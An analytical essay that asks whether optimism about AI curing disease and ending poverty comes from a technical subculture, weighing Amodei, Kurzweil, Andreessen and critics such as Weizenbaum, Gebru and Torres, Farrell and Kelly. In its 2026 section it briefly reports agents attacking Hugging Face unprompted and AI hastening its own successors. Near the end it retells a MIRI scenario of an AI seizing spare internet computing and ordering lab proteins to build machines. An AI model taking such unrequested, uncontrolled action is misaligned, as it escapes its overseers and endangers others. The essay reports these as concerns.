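# Is optimism about AI solving world problems a product of its technical community?

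## What AI optimists predict, and their reasons

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies predict that their technology will cure most diseases, speed up science many times over and make the world much richer, in some cases within ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, blogged in 2025 about a world "where we cure all diseases", a phrase quoted in PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, expects a new golden age of discovery in 10 to 15 years, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's account of his interview with Fortune, *Demis Hassabis για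 Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

Techno-optimism is the belief that technology, in this case AI, will solve most of the world's large problems. Critics often trace it to a technical community, by which they mean some mix of engineers, AI researchers, company founders, investors and rationalists. Rationalists belong to a movement that grew up around the website LessWrong and related blogs. They study how people reason and where they go wrong, and they were discussing advanced AI years before companies sold chatbots. A sociological critique explains why a group holds a belief without first examining the group's stated reasons for it.

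The people in this community disagree with one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the rationalists, answered one of Amodei's essays on AI risk with a post titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He complained that Amodei caricatures people who are more worried than he is and calls for too little action. Mowshowitz is not optimistic about the outcome, but he shares Amodei's premise that machines much more intelligent than people would change the world drastically, for good or ill. So a critic who calls "the technical community" optimistic may be describing only some of its founders and investors.

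### Amodei's framework

The most detailed case for the optimists is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei mostly leaves aside when very capable AI will arrive (he thought it could be as early as 2026, or much later) and predicts what would happen in the following five to ten years if everything goes right. He says more than once that his guesses could easily be wrong.

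Amodei dislikes the usual term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which he finds imprecise, and prefers "powerful AI". He uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, from writing code to ordering materials and directing an experiment, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

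Amodei reports that many biologists think of AI as a tool that analyses data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out as a professor directs graduate students, and invents new methods. Most of his later claims depend on AI having this wider role.

To estimate how much these systems would achieve, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. He similarly asks how much more gets done when someone adds intelligence and everything else stays the same, and calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. The returns are low wherever something else is the bottleneck, the slowest or scarcest step, which limits the whole process.

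He rejects two extreme answers. One is the "Singularity", in which AI improves itself and transforms the world within seconds or days; he thinks that real limits on building hardware and running biological experiments rule this out. The other is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds that just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would speed up progress. In between, he lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

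- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another, because each depends on the result of the last. A cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do no better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
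- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. Even an enormously better computer can predict its course only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He considers some of these constraints harmful, but adds that an AI with the right values would not want to break laws or hurt people to get past them.
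- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Among these limits, he treats only physical laws as absolute. Given time, he expects AI to find ways around many of the others. For example, a new technique might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or better science might make clinical trials cheaper. He expects the bottlenecks to be heavy at first and to loosen later. The key question, he says, is how fast and in what order they would loosen. The framework doesn't answer this, so it has to be answered field by field.

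### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's boldest prediction is that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

He starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks biologists could make such discoveries ten or more times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. He also thinks almost everything else in medicine follows from these discoveries.

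He thinks talent is the bottleneck here, for several reasons. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. Successful projects often began as afterthoughts, without massive funding. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many researchers, or many copies of an AI, could pursue them at once.

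This evidence is suggestive, but some of it has other explanations. Early success brings a scientist money, equipment and the best students, so a run of discoveries may reflect resources as well as talent. The scrappy projects only partly address that objection. CRISPR, Amodei's main example of needless delay, is also a less clear case than he suggests. He writes that scientists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in 1987 they had found only an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. Experiments did not confirm that bacteria use it as an immune defence until 2007, and the decisive work on editing followed in 2012. A cleverer biologist might well have guessed its function sooner, but would still have needed the experiments.

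Amodei settles on a tenfold speed-up because experiments take time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both imply a rate at least a hundred times the present one. The second leaves less time for experiments. Each line of research needs a minimum number of rounds of experiment, and each round takes a minimum time. Millions of AI copies could run many lines in parallel, so total output could grow very large, but no single line could finish before its own rounds were over. Those rounds may fit into ten years but probably not into one.

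Before doctors can prescribe a drug, it must pass clinical trials, which test it on people and are often slow. Amodei blames much of this slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge trials to detect an effect that small. The process goes faster when something works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, for example. If AI produces drugs that work that well, he thinks it is reasonable to allow about a year for each, from start to finish.

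From this he derives a list of results that includes reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method to compile the list, and the lifespan forecast is the least well supported item. He bases it mainly on the near doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75, which would make another doubling "on trend". He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Another doubling would instead require slowing ageing itself.

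Amodei is less confident outside medicine. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in Sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he names corruption, weak institutions and people's suspicion of treatments that work among the obstacles to closing that gap. He still guesses that around half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, partly because centrally run campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says will not happen by default. He claims least about peace and democracy, and sees no strong reason to think that AI favours either, since autocrats can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He is thus optimistic that AI will help with problems that research can solve, but when problems depend on politics he seems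 to be hopefully arguing for a good outcome more than predicting one.

### Kurzweil and Andreessen

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made much larger claims much earlier. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, by which he meant a change so rapid and deep that it would break the continuity of human history. He argues that the rate of progress grows exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next, and that when one kind of technology reaches its limits, another takes over.

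Amodei accepts a version of this loop. In 2024 he expected that AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because an even smarter system would face the same slow experiments and missing data. A critic who shows that intelligence meets bottlenecks has therefore made a serious point against Kurzweil, but would also have to show that the bottlenecks are tighter than Amodei thinks to make one against him.

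Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. It is closer to a creed than a forecast. Jones (2023), in Fortune, described 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's, that list what techno-optimists believe, such as that technology is the solution to environmental damage and that AI is a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted a line typical of its tone: "We believe Artificial Intelligence can save lives — if we let it."

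The last four words are political. Andreessen denounces efforts to regulate technology, and *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (Axios, 2023) reported his view that pausing AI development would cost lives that AI might have saved. Amodei also blames regulators for some delays, but he treats human constraints as one of five limits, and the other four would remain even without regulators. Andreessen gives hardly any dates or rates that later events could test, so the manifesto is a poor guide to what AI will do, though it illustrates an attitude well. His firm has not disowned it. Horowitz and Andreessen discussed it in a podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), which the firm posted again on 1 January 2026.

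### What the company heads say in 2026

Amodei has not pushed back his forecast for medicine. In 2024 he wrote that, on an aggressive timetable, the achievements on his list could come in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. In his September 2026 essay he wrote of the "next 5–10 years," which is the same period.

Amodei now says far more about the dangers of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to handle it. He thought powerful AI could be only one or two years away, and he described five kinds of danger: AI systems with hostile aims of their own; people who use AI to cause mass destruction; dictators or companies that use it to seize power; mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth; and instability from the speed of change. He repeated a prediction that AI could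 displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

In the same essay he answered the objection that diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, will be slow. He agreed that some firms will take years to adopt AI, but argued that this "merely" buys time, because start-ups will either help those firms adopt it or put them out of business. He also recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible, but left out that he had described the 20% as a dream scenario for poor countries.

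By June the medical forecast was more clearly conditional on regulatory reform. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and warned that without reform AI would overload that process. He wanted regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. For AI itself he wanted stricter rules, with compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Andreessen takes the opposite view on AI rules in his manifesto, though both men count as techno-optimists.

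In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a loop he had given much less weight in 2024. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that an AI that designs its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Not everyone accepts this, as the title of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*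 shows.

Hassabis has a grander vision but more doubts about present systems. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, Ta Nea reported. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said researchers probably still need one or two big breakthroughs, such as getting AI to learn continuously. He sounds surer in cnyes' Chinese-language report *2030年AGI倒數計時*, according to which he expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and cures for major diseases within our lifetimes.

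Much of Hassabis's confidence about medicine comes from AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Amodei also cites AlphaFold, as a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Hassabis wants to build on it to cut drug development from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. If that includes clinical trials, it is much faster than the year per drug that Amodei allows. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported Hassabis's claim that AGI would make it possible to colonize the galaxy beginning in 2030. He too has issued warnings, and TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* describes his call for safeguards in the time left before AGI.

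In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that humanity is close to building superintelligence, and that faster science and higher productivity will bring enormous gains in the quality of life (excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity*, 2025). He reasons that scientific progress drives progress in general, and he cites scientists who say that AI has already made them two or three times as productive. These are unmeasured impressions about the speed of research, whereas Amodei's limits also apply to what happens after a discovery. Altman also expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, a remark that Jackson (2025) highlighted in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*. He thinks that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass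 human intelligence by 2030*.

These warnings are consistent with the optimism. Amodei predicts great benefits and great dangers because he expects very capable AI to arrive soon and have very large effects. Someone who doubts that premise should discount both the warnings and the promises.

### Three different criticisms

Critics of these predictions make three separate claims. The first is that the belief comes from a culture. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likens many of Altman's statements to a teenager's first science-fiction novel, and Amodei himself complained in 2024 that talk of radical AI futures often reads like a fantasy for "a narrow subculture". The second is that the belief serves an interest. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter strongly in favour of growth and technology,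 calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, and Alberto mentions readers who took the September one for marketing before a stock market listing. The third is that the belief misjudges what intelligence can do, a mistake that the technology writer Kevin Kelly named thinkism. Any of these criticisms can be true without the others. A chief executive with billions at stake may be right about how biologists make discoveries, and a retired biologist who owns no shares and has never read science fiction may still overrate intelligence. Surveys can help to show whether the belief is confined to a culture, and company accounts can show who profits from it, but finding out whether more intelligence would cure cancer requires examining what is holding up the cure.

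## The charge that the optimism comes from a subculture

Critics who blame a subculture for AI optimism give several explanations. Its members may have inherited their ideas from older movements, or they may look to technology for what other people find in religion. Their work may have taught them to see every problem as an engineering problem. They may also make grand predictions because such predictions bring in money. Most critics combine some of these explanations, but each needs its own kind of evidence. For example, old books and personal connections can show where an idea came from, but showing that programming makes people overrate technology requires comparing programmers with people who don't program.

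### The habits of programmers

The argument that this optimism comes from professional habit is at least fifty years old. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had released ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary, who had seen him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, he was disturbed by how readily people believed that a gimmick understood them, and he became one of his field's fiercest critics.

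Weizenbaum wrote that a programmer creates a universe and makes its laws, which the computer obeys completely. He thought that such easy omnipotence corrupts some programmers. Ordinary professionals use a computer to solve a problem outside it, whereas "compulsive programmers" mostly want to keep working with the machine. They take on huge projects with vague goals, such as a system that can learn any board game, and stay convinced that they need to know only about computers. They often give up when the project requires them to learn about something else. When their programs fail, the mistake is their own and they can presumably find and fix it, so even failure gives them little reason to think that some things are beyond their control.

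Weizenbaum's evidence for these habits was what he had seen in computer centres, and the chapter contains no interviews or counts. Someone with these habits could plausibly expect better software to overcome disease and poverty. But Weizenbaum contrasted programmers with engineers, who in his view can accept that there are things they do not know. Amodei also does not fit the portrait well. He trained in biophysics, and he names cells, clinical trials and governments among the things that cannot be sped up at will.

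Weizenbaum suspected his colleagues' motives too. The New Republic reports that he called them an "artificial intelligentsia" that depended on military research money. He also thought computers had arrived just in time to preserve institutions that would otherwise have had to change. Some colleagues called him a "carbon-based chauvinist" in return. Kuipers thought Weizenbaum's book raised important concerns, but complained that its attacks on AI researchers distracted readers from its more valuable abstract points.

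In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for similar habits of mind in 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences that expressed or resisted an excessive trust in technology. People with this trust treat social problems as technical ones and expect a single technological fix, such as AI tutors to end inequality in schools. For each text, he then measured how far the trusting sentences outweighed the sceptical ones and how evenly the author balanced the two.

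The executives' views differed widely. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, they became more enthusiastic overall, but also more polarised. Many acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the solution. These results are evidence against a single Silicon Valley view, but they cannot show that the executives' trust in technology is excessive. Pérez-Urbina's method counts a sentence predicting that technology will bring prosperity as a sign of the doctrine, whether or not the prediction is well founded. Executives may have become more enthusiastic after ChatGPT because there was more money to be made, or because the technology had started to work.

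### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, attributed the optimism to the politics of the American West Coast. In *The Californian Ideology* (Mute, 1995), they described an unlikely alliance between the radicals of the 1960s counterculture and free-market entrepreneurs. The radicals hoped that computer networks would become an electronic agora where everyone could speak freely, while the entrepreneurs hoped for an electronic marketplace that governments would leave alone. These hopes conflict in many ways, but both groups believed that technology drives social change, a view called technological determinism, and both expected computer networks to set people free. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) also puts technological determinism at the root of the ideology.

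Barbrook and Cameron thought the freedom on offer was for an elite. They compared it with Thomas Jefferson's ideal of liberty, which slave owners had found easy to accept. Their evidence came from texts and political history, and they wrote to provoke. In an interview with Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook discussed the inspiration they took from *The German Ideology*, in which Marx and Engels attacked the fashionable philosophers of their day.

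According to the publisher of *The Internet Revolution*, a later edition of Barbrook and Cameron's essay, Silicon Valley's boosters called the essay the work of "looney lefties". The publisher believes that the corporate takeover of the internet has since proved the two men right. A few large companies did come to dominate a network that was supposed to free people from large institutions, which counts in their favour. That outcome has less bearing on medicine, where a treatment can work whatever its inventors' politics.

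### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the belief much further back. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements that they now criticise. In a 2024 paper they argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the effort to build AGI, and they combined the initials into the acronym TESCREAL:

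- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It took shape in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation of a Singularity like the one Kurzweil predicts.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe. Its leading advocate, Ben Goertzel, helped to popularise the term AGI.
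- Rationalism is the movement around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

On this account, the link between them is eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling which traits people pass on. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, eugenics began with Francis Galton in the 19th century, and its followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and other people to have fewer or none. In the 20th century some eugenicists proposed to go beyond humanity instead of merely perfecting it, and this became transhumanism. A second wave followed when genetic engineering made it seem possible to change people within one generation. Gebru and Torres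 think AGI continues this project, because its builders want to create a superior being. They also think the movement has kept old prejudices, including a fixation on IQ. On DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which presents their paper, they argue that the resulting AI systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They often cite Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In a conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres pointed out that Bostrom is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres invented the acronym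 to save space because so many people in their paper had similar lists of connections.

The paper also traces the bundle's funding. Jaiswal reports its claim that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and other current or former billionaires have together put in tens of billions of dollars. Gebru remembers a time when researchers laughed at Musk's warnings about AI and she could ignore the movement. She told Truthdig's audience that she no longer could, now that companies such as Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

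All this is good evidence that the ideas spread through a small network with rich patrons, but weaker evidence that they drive the race to build AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and a company like Microsoft would presumably have invested in a promising product without Bostrom's influence. The ideas' eugenic ancestry also has more to do with values than with forecasts, since someone who finds eugenics abhorrent can still expect AI to cure cancer. But that ancestry may help explain why people in this network think so highly of intelligence and therefore expect so much from adding more of it.

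Ozy Brennan, who writes from inside the rationalist and effective altruist communities, objects that the label groups together people with different views. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan contrasts Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI costs lives, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of rationalism, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and wants to halt research indefinitely. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

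Brennan also accuses Torres of mistaking thought experiments for plans. Philosophers in these circles ask whether a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction could outweigh many certain deaths, but they generally regard a "yes" as a paradox to escape from. The large effective altruist funders still spend part of their money on people alive now. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years.

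Yet Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting and free speech for granted. People who talk mostly to others with the same assumptions tend not to notice them. This claim is more modest than Gebru and Torres's and easier to defend, because it can be true even if people who share the assumptions want opposite things.

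### Why critics attack hope and fear together

Many critics of techno-optimism reject Yudkowsky's warnings as firmly as they reject the optimists' promises. Torres told Truthdig's audience that the people who want to speed AI up and the people who expect it to kill everyone imagine the same good future, in which humans become digital and immortal and colonise space. The two groups differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. In an article on the alarm about AI in September 2026, the British magazine Prospect likewise says that "boosters" and "doomers" differ less than people suppose, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

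The critics also have a political reason. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert quoted in Prospect, warns that governments which write rules for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology they already have. Gebru and Torres add that a company can escape responsibility for products that harm people today by presenting itself as the guardian of humanity's future. These worries about where attention goes are reasonable, but they would be just as reasonable if AI were about to become extremely powerful, so they cannot show that it isn't.

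The critics also have to explain why the same network has produced some of the most hopeful people in AI and some of the most frightened. Its shared ideas may explain why members expect AI to transform the world, but not why only some of them expect the result to be good. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and now warns that it could wipe out humanity, attributes the difference to mood and says he is "mildly depressed".

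Hinton's remark appears in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the most careful study of what the two camps have in common. Fisher and Severini, both at Georgetown University, set aside whether AI will be good or bad and ask why some people expect it to transform society at all. They call these people transformationalists and their opponents skeptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence turns out to be possible.

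Fisher and Severini conclude from the writings of both camps that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. People have confidently answered the last question for over a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from this. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

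Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, asserted in 1983 that the Singularity was bound to come. He said that nobody could yet predict the technical process behind it, and that the process was "not important". Kurzweil's version is more sophisticated because he allows for individual technologies to level off. But a sceptic could accept every figure on his charts and still doubt that the pattern will continue, and no expert on computer chips could settle that question. In 1993 Vinge added a social argument, that people would do anything to build such a machine before their rivals did. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in the coming transformation itself creates this pressure to be first, and so can help to start the race that believers expect.

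Their finding fits Kurzweil better than it fits Amodei. Whether biology can advance ten times faster depends on how scientists make discoveries and how long their experiments take. Biologists can study both without agreeing on the direction of history. But even Amodei has to judge how quickly the obstacles can be overcome once machines are smarter than people, and he has little besides past technologies to guide him. This is why Fisher and Severini want the debate to include other kinds of experts.

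### A religion of progress

Many critics compare the belief to a religion, as the programmer Maciej Cegłowski did in a widely shared talk in 2016. Adam Becker, an American science writer, makes the comparison at book length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls the belief an "ideology of technological salvation", which holds that if people can give AI the right goals and avoid the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who reviewed the book favourably, likens the heads of AI companies to the alchemists who won the support of the Emperor Rudolf II in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). The alchemists promised a stone that would heal disease and prolong life, much as Amodei promises cures for most cancers and a doubled lifespan.

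Their best evidence is the order of events. Vinge described his Singularity decades before anyone built a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky developed their ideas in the 2000s. Becker traces some of these ideas to Isaac Asimov and other science fiction writers of the 1930s to 1960s. So the early believers could not have based their vision on the performance of today's systems. Farrell thinks a "monocultural community" of rationalists, longtermists and Singularity enthusiasts has captured the debate as a result. He adds that the AI companies can shape the debate further because they hold nearly all the data on what the newest systems can do.

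The order of events could also count in the believers' favour, since a correct prediction must come before the event. Farrell allows that the first breakthroughs might never have come without the believers' visions. He cites the sociologist Max Weber's argument that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work hard and accumulate the capital that modern industry needed. Some believers, including Yudkowsky, started out as optimists about AI and grew steadily more pessimistic, which suggests that the community has been open to at least some arguments against its hopes.

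The belief has also spread well beyond the Bay Area. Farrell concluded from off-the-record conversations, which readers cannot check, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon, and that this expectation was the main reason the United States denied China its most advanced AI chips. If he is right, "subculture" describes the belief's origin better than its current holders.

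In an earlier post, *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), Farrell applied the comparison to Andreessen's manifesto, in which he counted "we believe" 113 times. He took the phrase "religion of the engineers" from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it against the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French thinker of the early 19th century. The Saint-Simonians wanted an elite to rebuild society on engineering principles. They glorified the state, whereas Andreessen glorifies markets and names Hayek as a patron saint. But Farrell argues that both invoke a magnificent future to dismiss present disagreements, and that both treat anyone who objects as an enemy of progress.

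Farrell's serious point, about who gains, draws on *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes ordinary people better off only when they have enough power to claim a share. Employers can choose to use AI to watch or replace workers, and Farrell thinks that faith in progress hides this choice. He calls Andreessen's creed a "prosperity gospel" because investors and founders who accept it can believe that whatever makes them rich also does good.

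Some of Farrell's readers asked him not to attribute these views to engineers. One, an engineer, preferred the name "the Entrepreneur's Religion", while another replied that Andreessen had started out as a programmer and that plenty of ordinary engineers agree with him. Blog comments are limited evidence, but the objectors had found a real weakness in Farrell's argument, because he was inferring a profession's beliefs from one investor's manifesto.

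### Money and sincerity

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain the link between investment and vague promises. Ordinary hype raises expectations and soon disappoints them. What he calls deep hype promises to transform civilisation at a point so distant and ill-defined that almost nobody can check the promise now, and investors may therefore stay interested for much longer. When a product with one narrow use, such as insulin, fails, its makers have little else to promise, whereas the makers of a technology meant for every use can move on to a new promise.

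AGI suits this purpose because it has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists that definition alongside rival ones. According to Prospect, Altman has also described AGI as a machine that can replace a "median" human. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that where definitions are this unclear, company leaders offer "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that sound credible because people with scientific authority describe them. These fictions attract investment, which makes them look more credible. Venture capitalists, who invest in young and risky companies, may find even an unlikely promise worth backing, because one company that grows enormously can make up for many failures.

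He bases this on public statements and documents from the leaders of AGI companies, but does not test whether vaguer promises raise more money. His account fits Andreessen's manifesto and Hassabis's talk of colonizing the galaxy much better than it fits Amodei, who names diseases and gives a period of years, so anyone will be able to check his predictions in the 2030s. Belsunces Gonçalves also says the champions of AGI reject democratic regulation, although Amodei has asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models.

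Critics can find a financial motive for gloomy predictions as easily as for hopeful ones. Fisher and Severini report Andreessen's accusation that chief executives who warn about AI want regulations that would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. If both promises and warnings serve a company's interests, those interests do not explain why its head makes one rather than the other.

The crudest form of the financial explanation is that the leaders do not believe what they say. Several insiders have made sacrifices that are hard to reconcile with this. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result (OpenAI later let him keep them). In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that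 the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Prospect reports. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

All three men fear AI. Their actions are good evidence that people inside the companies really expect it to become extremely powerful, but little evidence of whether those people expect it to end poverty. There is less evidence that the optimists have made sacrifices. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes simple greed a less likely motive, but most of the giving is still to come, and the founders would remain very rich and influential afterward.

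Most of the critics do not accuse anyone of lying. Farrell thinks the great majority of people in this community are no more hypocritical than anyone else, although he suspects founders find it hard to understand a criticism when their next funding round depends on not understanding it. Prospect says the technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Investors probably prefer founders who believe in what they are selling, and engineers who think AGI is a fantasy are less likely to apply for a job building it, so the companies would fill up with sincere believers whether or not the belief was right.

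## The objection that intelligence alone does not get things done

People can be sincere about AI and still overrate what intelligence does. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, and expanded it in a 2017 article, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He uses "thinkism" to mean the idea that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly wrote mainly about how scientists make discoveries. Later critics have asked how long people take to put a working technology to use.

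### Kelly's argument from experiments

Kelly was answering a story about the Singularity from the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the story, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how to design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to several laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines. The institute remarked that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly thought this remark revealed the institute's mistake, which was to assume that only thinking time is missing.

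He accepts much of the rest. He sees nothing in physics or in the human mind that rules out a machine as clever as a person, and he thinks a cleverer one could well exist before 2045. But he expects "not much" to happen the day after it appears, for these reasons:

- Nobody knows how cells age, and the answer is not hidden in the papers that biologists have already published. A machine that had read them all would still lack the facts.
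- The missing facts have to come from experiments. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
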